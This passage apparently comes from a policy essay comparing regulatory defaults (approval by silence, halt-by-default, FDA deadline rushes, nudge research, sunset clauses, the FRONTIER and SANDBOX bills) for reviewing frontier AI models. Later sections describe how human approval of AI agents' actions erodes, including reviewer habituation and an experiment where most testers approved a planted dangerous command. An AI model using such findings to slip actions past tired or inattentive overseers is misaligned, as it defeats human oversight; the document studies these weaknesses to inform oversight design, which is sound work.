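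Italy's law on administrative procedure also treats silence as consent, except in fields such as health, the environment, cultural heritage, public safety and immigration. Italian courts have disagreed about whether silence can approve an application that does not meet the legal requirements. If it can, the authority has to annul the approval to undo it. Otherwise the applicant never had an approval, and may find this out only after putting up the building. The chapter on Italy in the book by Dragos and colleagues is subtitled "Between (Desired) Simplification and (Practical) Complication".

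France made the most dramatic change. For well over a century, silence had generally meant refusal, but a 2013 law made two months of silence mean acceptance. The law itself excluded requests for money and most appeals, among other things, and the government excluded many more procedures by decree. French citizens now have to look up which rule applies to a particular request, whereas silence used to mean refusal in nearly every case. The title of the book's chapter on France raises the question of whether the reform was "a failed revolution".

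Most of the exceptions to silent approval follow the same logic as the EU's refusal to approve medicines or pesticides by silence, and others protect the state's money, so they are not a sign of bad drafting. But they leave silent approval only for cases where a mistaken approval does fairly little harm, and those are also the cases where slow officials do the least damage. A country that generally treats silence as approval would probably make an exception for frontier models, at least if its legislators believed the models could be dangerous.

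Silent approval also changes what officials do as the deadline approaches. An official who cannot finish reviewing an application in time can refuse it to avoid responsibility for an unchecked approval. The applicant then gets a quick refusal instead of a slower approval. The official could also ask for another document, as Kelsey did with better reason. Either response protects the public from an unchecked approval but defeats the purpose of the rule, and a defensive refusal would still count as a success in statistics on how many applications were decided on time.

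Approval by silence may be hard to use because the applicant has no document to show. A bank asked to finance a hotel, for example, will want to see a permit. Spain and Italy therefore let applicants ask the authority to certify that the deadline has passed. In Italy, if the authority ignores this request too, the applicant can make a formal declaration instead. Neighbours who want to challenge the hotel also have trouble, because they may not know it has been approved and the authority has given no reasons for them to dispute.

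The certificate helps prove that approval was given, but it does not make the approval valid. A French authority can withdraw an unlawful approval within four months, whether it approved in writing or by silence. An AI developer under such a rule could release its model on day 31, sign contracts with hospitals, and learn in the third month that its clearance was unlawful because the file was incomplete.

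### Silence among diplomats

Diplomats use silence procedures to agree on texts without meeting. The chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed unless a member objects in time, which is called "breaking silence". NATO and the EU's governments have done this for decades, mostly with texts their representatives have already negotiated.

The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure in March 2020, when Covid prevented it from meeting normally. Its president could circulate a draft decision for at least 72 hours, and the draft passed if none of the 193 member states objected. The Assembly normally decides by majority vote, so this temporarily gave every country a veto. In early April the Assembly adopted a resolution calling for global solidarity against the virus. A rival Russian draft, which also criticized sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval,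 failed because several countries objected.

That June, Britain stopped a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary by breaking silence on behalf of a group that included the United States and India. The group objected to one phrase, "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a Chinese government slogan. Negotiators replaced the phrase, and the declaration went through. In an ordinary vote, the group could have lost, or let the phrase pass and explained its reservations in a speech.

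Silence counted as approval under both SOLAS and the Assembly's procedure, but with nearly opposite effects. Stopping a SOLAS amendment usually takes objections from more than a third of members, so one reluctant government can't hold up the rest. In the Assembly, one government's objection was enough, which made the procedure quick for uncontroversial texts and nearly useless for anything else. An international AI body that wanted to adopt safety standards by silence would have to decide how many objections defeat a proposal, because the default's effect depends largely on that number.

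A body can also get around an objection by changing who can object. In February 2003, France and Belgium, supported by Germany, broke silence at NATO to stop it from planning Turkey's defence before the invasion of Iraq. The alliance moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and the remaining members agreed within days.

For a small delegation, 72 hours is very little time to translate a text, send it home and get instructions. It may stay silent because its ministry was closed for the weekend rather than because it approves. Larger countries have staff watching for such deadlines, so a procedure that gives every member the same formal veto still favours those that can review a text fastest.

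### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even if missing it doesn't result in automatic approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for a drug that promised a significant advance and twelve months, later ten, for a standard drug. If the FDA was late, the drug still had to wait, but the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the nine-in-ten target.

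In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the researchers' data. Carpenter acknowledged them but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems. That is about thirteen drugs, so reclassifying two or three could noticeably change the result.

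Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried again with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), first looking at the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. For the most important drugs, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending application in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before there were deadlines, approvals had been relatively unlikely in the sixth month, so it is hard to explain the peak by anything but the deadline.

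A comparison of 337 drugs after approval took into account the disease each drug treated, how novel it was and how experienced the company was. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Companies also discontinued some forms of these drugs more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

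Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review and so may end up close to the deadline, but drugs approved after the deadline had taken even longer, and they were in the comparison group. If difficulty were the only cause, they should have made that group look worse. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials cut short the last stage of the review, when they settle warning labels and plans for managing a drug's risks. An official who knows that a drug will probably be approved may not want to miss a deadline over the wording of its label.

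In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so he had an interest in the outcome but also knew the agency's records well. Their objection is to the claim that the bunching of approvals before deadlines led to safety problems. The bunching itself is much better established.

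Evidence from other countries makes the harm somewhat more plausible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64% came in December, more than twice the roughly 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods later had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and they found the pattern strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Approval dates are not random, so companies' own schedules could explain part of the surge. But the year-end rush does not depend on the American fee system or on the disputed FDA dataset.

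All of these drugs needed express approval. Halt-by-default stops a regulator from approving a product by forgetting about it, but an official under pressure can still approve one too quickly. If Congress required CAISI to clear each frontier model and cut the agency's budget whenever a review took more than 30 days, CAISI would probably issue many of the clearances on days 28 and 29.

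## How often do people override a default?

Whoever faces a default can usually act before the deadline, as the EPA did with about one in nine new chemicals up to 2005. Nobody knows how many new chemicals the agency would have restricted if it had needed to approve each one, so that figure doesn't show whether the default held it back. To measure a default's effect, researchers need to compare people who face the same choice under different defaults. They have mostly studied employees and consumers.

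### Pensions and organ donors

In 1998 a large American company stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and began enrolling them automatically. Unless they opted out, it put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment. According to Choi, Laibson and colleagues, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that the change raised participation among new employees by 48 percentage points. About 86% of new employees under automatic enrollment were in the plan, so roughly one in seven had overridden the default.

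Fifteen months after the change, participation across the whole company had risen by only 11 percentage points, because the company did not automatically enrol people who already worked there. The default also affected how much people saved and where they invested it. Many new employees kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default money market fund, although few people had picked that combination before the change, when they had to choose for themselves.

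The other classic study is about organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Among those told that residents were not donors unless they opted in, 42% agreed to donate. Among those told that residents were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them chose to donate. Since most people who had to choose said yes, failing to opt in was a poor guide to what people wanted.

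Johnson and Goldstein then looked at real records in Europe. In four countries where people had to opt in, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people had agreed to donate. In seven countries that presumed consent, the figure ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of under 16 million, but the rate had not changed.

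The Austrian figure counts everyone who had not opted out, including people who had never heard of the register. Being registered as a donor also doesn't guarantee a transplant, because families object, some doctors are reluctant to rely on presumed consent, and the organ has to match a patient. After adjusting for differences in religion, education and medical facilities, Johnson and Goldstein found 16.4 actual donors per million people under presumed consent, compared with 14.1 without it. This difference of about 16% is far smaller than the gap in consent. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends spending on the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

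Even the 16% may be too high. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to presumed consent between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations from people who had died rose by about 7% on average, which could easily have been chance. Donations from living people fell by 29%. The estimates are rough because England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched during the pandemic, which disrupted surgery more in some countries than in others.

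Güntürkün and colleagues favour the explanation that people think the new default has solved the shortage. In their surveys and experiments, people under presumed consent were more likely to believe there were already enough organs, and less willing to give one to a friend or a stranger. Government review of AI models might have a similar side effect if outside researchers tested models less because they assumed officials had checked them. That is only a guess, but the effect would matter most under proceed-by-default, where a model can be released even if no official has checked it.

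### Effort, implied advice and loss aversion

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort. People may also take the default as advice from whoever set it. And they tend to treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and most people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

Effort can't fully explain why people keep defaults, because people in the online experiment could change their answer with one click and the two defaults still produced results 40 points apart. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested all three explanations across the published experiments. Two trained assistants rated how much each explanation was likely to apply to each experiment, based on its design. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation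 or the status quo, but the effort of switching made no measurable difference.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the effort required hardly varied between the experiments, whereas it varies a great deal in actual policy. Chile, for instance, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarized statement. Objecting to a default can also be easy or hard for a reviewer. An FDA official can stop a drug trial by telephone, while an agency that wants to deny a waiver under the SANDBOX Act must write an analysis of the risks.

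Reviewers may also take a default as implied advice. If a law lets models through unless somebody objects, an official may reasonably conclude that Congress wanted most of them released. But Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a default had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set it, so officials who thought industry lobbyists had written the rule might resist it.

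### The dispute over size

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the experiments with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effect varied a lot. Forty-six of the 58 sets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that the default lowered uptake. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and probably smaller for environmental choices, where people may have firmer views.

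Three years later, Mertens and colleagues published a broader analysis of "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything or changing the price much. Defaults are one kind, along with reminders, labels and simpler forms. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Experiments that work are more likely to be published, which inflates the average published effect. After correcting for this, they put the overall effect at 0.04, which is practically zero.

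The title of the reanalysis is too sweeping to apply to defaults. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, the corrected estimate of the effect was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The evidence for and against an effect was about evenly balanced. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The reanalysis casts much more doubt on nudges that only give people information, for which the estimate was zero in both analyses.

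Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for publication bias and found signs that, if anything, experiments with large effects were missing from the literature, perhaps because researchers see little reason to publish another demonstration that defaults work. They warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much between experiments.

Later summaries haven't settled the matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a range of 0.17 to 1.00. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a study that pooled fourteen earlier meta-analyses of nudges and found an average effect of 0.27, which held up under one correction for bias but fell almost to zero under another. The article also reports that nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points in trials by two government nudge units, compared with 8.7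 in trials published in academic journals. This comparison provides little evidence about defaults, because it left out the only government trial that had changed a default.

A third camp objects to the averages themselves. Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check the statistics in behavioural science, argues that both the raw and the corrected figures are meaningless because they average results that have nothing in common. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), which Goldstein of the organ donor study co-wrote, takes a similar view. Joining a pension plan and paying to offset the carbon from a flight, for example, seem to have little in common except a pre-ticked box.

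The dispute leaves the pension result largely unchanged. Selective publication may explain why that company became famous, but it could not have caused nearly half of the new employees to be enrolled in the plan. The research can't provide an override rate that applies to a regulator reviewing a frontier model.

### When somebody wants the default to fail

The company with the pension plan had little reason to talk its employees out of it, but some companies want people to leave the default. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred American banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. By default, customers now had no overdraft service for these transactions and paid no fee. Banks stood to lose a great deal of money if customers kept this default, and they also ran the process for opting in.

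Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls defaults like the one for bank overdrafts "slippery". Effort usually keeps people in a default, but banks made staying more trouble than leaving, as Willis explains in a short version of the argument on Credit Slips (*When Nudges Fail*, 2013). For example, if a customer gets the same sales pitch at every visit, the easiest way to end it is to agree. Willis also points out that the people who leave may be the ones the default would have helped most, which for overdrafts means customers who often run out of money.

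Willis concludes that a protective default is unlikely to work when a firm has the motive and the means to get people to opt out, unless other regulation backs up the default. It may even do harm by making politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

An AI developer has more motive and means to override a default than a bank's customer, and far more than an employee who forgets to return a pension form. Laziness won't keep it in a default it dislikes. In the earlier example, waiting cost the developer $20 million a week, so paying a lawyer to fill in a form would cost very little by comparison. If the law let developers opt out of a review by filing a notice, nearly all of those in a hurry would file one.

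Halt-by-default is sturdier because the developer can't override it alone. But the developer will put its effort into getting an official's approval, and it can send extra data, offer briefings, telephone every few days and complain to the official's superiors. It has to win over only one office, whereas the banks had to win over millions of customers one at a time. Under proceed-by-default, the official may hear from nobody with comparable resources who wants an objection. Halting therefore seems likely to be overridden more easily than proceeding, though this is an inference from consumer finance and nobody has measured it in AI.

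The motivated party can also be the government, as when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. That default slipped towards caution.

Exceptions matter for the same reason. Under the OMB order on high-impact AI, an agency that wants to keep a system can itself waive the safeguards for it. The waiver would be harder to get if another agency had to grant it.

### Do officials behave like consumers?

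Officials probably override defaults more often than consumers do, because deciding is their job. If an official lets a dangerous product through, the file will show who was responsible for reviewing it. Colleagues or a supervisor may also step in before the deadline. An office can remind its reviewers that time is running out, as Frances Kelsey's did, while a person who keeps putting off a pension decision usually gets no such reminder.

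Other features of the job make officials less likely to override a default. A reviewer sees the same default in every file, unlike a consumer who faces the pension form once, and can fall into a routine of accepting it. Objecting usually takes an official more work than a click, and the consequences of the decision fall on other people. An official can get into trouble for a bad approval, but an objection that angers a powerful company brings trouble sooner and more reliably.

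The FDA issues a rush of approvals just before deadlines, which shows that even trained officials with legal duties respond to how a procedure is set up, though this isn't evidence of how they respond to a default.

Programmers who review code written by AI agents are a closer comparison in some respects, because they have technical training, work alongside colleagues and make decisions that stay on a public record. An agent proposes a change to a shared program, and a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such proposals, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth.

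Approval of the agents' code rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date, which is not what one would expect if the cause was that the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that explanation, since they had no direct measure of code quality. The proposed changes did not get smaller either. In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell over the first half of 2025, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

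Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also dropped by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had stopped looking closely. The drop is suggestive, but an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so some of it would have happened even if everyone had read every line. The median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the proposals were waiting in a longer queue.

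These programmers were not government officials. They all worked under a rule that required express approval, so the results can't show whether they would have objected more or less often if silence had counted as approval. The results do suggest that halt-by-default can weaken with repetition, because a reviewer who has approved fifty harmless files may read the next one less carefully.

### Approval and veto

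Engineers had to choose between the two defaults for machines long before anyone reviewed AI models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the human approves, while at level six it tells the human what it has chosen and goes ahead unless the human stops it in time.

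Suppose a machine has selected some old files to delete while its supervisor is at lunch. At level five, the files are still there an hour later and the work has stalled, while at level six the files have been deleted. The two levels produce the same result if the supervisor is at the desk and paying attention, so they differ mainly when the supervisor is not.

Engineers later called the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared them by having twelve people each supervise one, two or four simulated drones. For some participants, the computer's advice was wrong 5% of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both management by exception and flying the drones by hand. This fits the idea that a request for approval makes people look at a decision they might otherwise miss. But the sample was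 tiny, and supervising four drones is a light load compared with reviewing a software agent's output. The experiment can't show whether people would still look at each decision after two hundred requests.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow automatically with its capability. A very capable agent can still wait for permission, though the person in charge of it may not want to keep granting it.

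### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It started out as a level-five system that asked before each action by default, though users could turn the requests off. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how users behaved, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

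Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who has turned off approval requests can only step in by interrupting. Experienced users relied less on approving and more on vetoing, but practice may not have changed their habits. People who trusted the agent from the start may be the ones who went on to use it 750 times.

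Their veto was also weaker than the one at level six, because the agent doesn't pause for objections. The user can stop what it does next, but a command that takes a second to run will usually finish before the user can stop it.

By the summer, many Claude Code users had at least partly abandoned its default of asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either worked that way or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Keeping a pension default takes no effort, but this one interrupted users dozens of times a day, which made keeping it more trouble than opting out. In August Anthropic replaced it with an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the others through.

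Anthropic published these figures to defend that change, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Users approved 97% of the requests. That could have been reasonable if nearly all of them were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

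The testers were not working on their own computers or projects, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. Someone protecting a company's customer records might block more of the dangerous commands, but even if they blocked several times as many, most would still get through.

Such an approval is weak evidence that a request is safe, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose that 5% of requests are dangerous and that a user refuses 13.6% of those and 3% of the safe ones. The chance that an approved request is dangerous is then about 4.5%. After fifty requests, when the user catches only 5% of the dangerous ones, it is 4.9%. In the running example, the risk was 4.3% after silence from an overloaded reviewer who finished a fifth of the files, so a tired user's explicit approval is slightly weaker evidence of safety than that reviewer's silence. The comparison is limited because a model review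 gets thirty days rather than two seconds. But a law that requires a signature for every release does not guarantee that the person signing has read the file.

Claude Code can also present a plan before starting a large task and ask whether to go ahead. The same users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Some of that gap must come from the plans themselves, since a plan gives users much more to object to than a routine command does. But plans also arrive less often, and users have a reason to read them because a bad plan wastes hours. An office that had to approve every minor update to every frontier model would face a constant stream of requests like those for single actions.

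## Do expiry dates force a decision?

An approval given without much thought can last for decades if nobody has to review it. A sunset clause prevents this by ending a law, power, order or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. A law normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but a law with a sunset clause lapses if the legislature does nothing. In 1994, for example, Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. It never passed a renewal, so the ban ended in September 2004.

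When a ban reaches its expiry date, people may go ahead with whatever it prohibited, but when a permit expires, its holder has to stop.

### Deciding twice

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the case for sunset clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers who respond to a new risk know little about it at first. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again after they have seen some results. Gersen argued that lawmakers should generally prefer temporary laws for newly recognized risks, which is a fair description of the risks from frontier AI.

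Lawmakers can also amend or repeal a permanent law when they learn more. But a repeal needs time on a crowded agenda and a majority in each chamber, and the people who benefit from the law only have to block the repeal. Under a sunset clause, those people have to assemble a majority to renew the law.

Suppose a new law has a 60% chance of being good and worth $10 million a year, and a 40% chance of being bad and costing $10 million a year. If it stays in force for ten years regardless, its expected value is $20 million. Now suppose it expires after two years, a review then establishes whether it is good, and the legislature renews it only if it is. The first two years are worth $4 million on average and the other eight $48 million, for a total of $52 million.

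The extra $32 million comes entirely from the review. If the legislature learns nothing and renews the law anyway, the total falls back to $20 million, minus the cost of the renewal. If the review works but gridlock makes some good laws lapse too, the sunset clause is still worth having unless more than two-thirds of the good laws lapse.

One objection to expiry dates is that each renewal gives lobbyists another opportunity. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks suit politicians, because a company that needs a renewal every year or two has a reason to keep donating. Economists studied the research credit during those years, so Congress had some evidence. But Congress usually renewed the credit along with dozens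 of other tax breaks, which left little room to judge any of them separately.

Renewal can also become a formality. Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have continued it for more than four decades.

### Sunset laws in the American states

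Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, with support from Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government. By 1981, 36 American states had such laws, which set end dates for state agencies. Legislators were supposed to review each agency before its date arrived. Many of the agencies were small boards that each licensed a trade, such as barbering.

Common Cause found in 1982 that the states had reviewed roughly 1,500 agencies under sunset laws, ending about one in five and changing about a third. Government bodies seldom close, so that is a high closure rate. But many of the closed agencies were minor or barely active, and some of their work moved to other offices. It is also unclear how many would have closed without a sunset law.

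Enthusiasm faded within a few years. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and saved little money, and board members and the trades they licensed turned up to defend the boards.

Texas is the best-known state to have kept its sunset law. Its permanent Sunset Advisory Commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, and has its own staff. Agencies usually come up for review every twelve years. An agency must first submit a self-evaluation. The staff then investigate and publish recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing before the legislature votes. The state has abolished about forty agencies since 1977. More often it keeps the agency and changes how it works, so the number of closures understates the effect of the reviews.

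### Two security laws in Congress

Congress has no equivalent of the Texas commission, and two of its recent expiry dates have mostly led to short extensions.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, through temporary funding bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

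Hardly anyone seems to want the cyber threat-sharing law to end. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035, and that banks, utilities and other industries are asking for the same. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law. He will not allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate in November, so if the stalemate then ends, the cause will be the election rather than the expiry date.

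The lapses don't seem to have done much visible harm. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But the alliance's members had already committed to sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other companies from starting.

Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by defining "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers. A ten-year expiry date should prompt Congress to consider this kind of new information, but Daniel said the fight over renewal had distracted people from other questions of cybersecurity policy.

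The other law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Some of these renewals were contested. In 2024 a proposal to require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' information failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress added other limits on the FBI's searches and renewed the law for only two years, so that it would revisit the question soon.

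It came back in April 2026. A group of legislators from both parties held out for a warrant rule, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*. The law was still in force in June, when another short extension failed in the House as members left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) describes. Section 702 expired on June 12, for the first time in its history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated with a post by McKinney (2026), *Victory! 702 has Expired!*

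The surveillance continued because a court approves the program once a year, and the agencies may keep collecting messages until that approval runs out, even if the law expires first. Companies must still hand over the messages, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The court last approved the program in March, so the agencies may keep collecting until March 2027.

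This cushion is partly sensible, because Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing by the government's count, as McDaniel notes, and few people would want that to depend on the House's recess dates. But it also removed most of the pressure to decide. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general were still asking Congress to restore the law, and by the 18th nobody had settled whether it would go into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

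An older surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The government had used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, a program Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress missed the deadline by a day, then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline probably helped, because the program's supporters could not wait for public anger to pass. But a federal appeals court had ruled the program unlawful that May, which also put pressure on Congress.

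### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Expiry dates for single orders come much sooner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would let the secretary of commerce issue an order suspending or restricting the release, further development or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

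The secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that sets out the facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

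Suppose our developer receives a provisional order and has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it doesn't ask, the secretary can issue a final order from day 11. If it asks on day 1, the secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends a week after the decision, on day 38 at the latest. A developer that asks early can therefore make the order end sooner. If the secretary never decides, there can be no final order, and the provisional one ends on day 45.

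The developer could then put the model back on the market. The secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the department missed the expiry date, the government could not stop the model again on the evidence it already had. New test results might count as different facts, but the developer would probably dispute that.

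The halt would therefore end if an official said nothing, whereas a drug trial stays on hold if the FDA is late. Under Anthropic's proposal for provisional remedies, the halt ends if a court says nothing.

The bill's approach is defensible. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so the expiry date is the developer's main protection in the first weeks. Without it, an administration could keep a disfavoured company's model off the market indefinitely on a preliminary judgment. A short halt also does much less harm than an open-ended one, so it makes sense to require less evidence for the first 45 days than for the next 90.

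Expiry dates are weakest when a danger persists. Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the developer has no fix. The model is as dangerous on day 90 as it was on day 1, but the secretary has to prove the danger again about four times a year, and missing one renewal would release the model. The work is probably manageable for one or two models, since most of the old finding would still be true. It would be harder for an office that had ten such orders and was losing many of its staff.

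A renewal would at least be harder to treat as a formality than a notice continuing a national emergency. The secretary would have to publish it, send Congress the reasons within three days and defend it in court if the developer sued. If the department had published methods for measuring the risk, it would also have to apply them. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish a notice when an order lapses. Congress would hear within seven days, while the public might not learn that the halt had ended until the model reappeared.

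### Waivers that are hard to refuse twice

The SANDBOX Act is a bill that would let AI companies ask for waivers of federal rules. A waiver would last two years, but the holder could ask for up to four two-year renewals, so it could last ten years in total.

Under the text in AGORA, the director of the White House science office "shall grant" a renewal, with two exceptions. One applies when relevant information or circumstances have materially changed, so that the company needs to submit a new or amended application. The other applies when the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The director has no general power to refuse because nobody has learned anything from the experiment or because its benefits were small.

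The company must report on its waiver 40 days after it starts, around the halfway point, and 30 days before it expires. Each report covers the number of consumers involved, any harm and any unforeseen risks. These reports are useful evidence, and a serious accident would probably count as a material change. But the last one is due only 30 days before the waiver ends, and the agency whose rule is waived has no formal role in the renewal.

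That is a particular problem for a waiver that took effect because an agency missed its 90-day deadline, since nobody there may ever have assessed the risks. Two years later, the director has to ask whether anything has changed since the waiver began, with no official assessment to compare against. The expiry date could have been a second chance to do the review, but under these conditions renewal mostly extends the result of the missed deadline.

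The bill has no rule for what happens if the director ignores a renewal request. On a literal reading, the waiver would expire, because only a grant extends it. The company could then sue the director for failing to do something the law requires, so it would have good reason to complain loudly before the expiry date. Consumers would have a harder time, although the bill lets them challenge a renewal in court.

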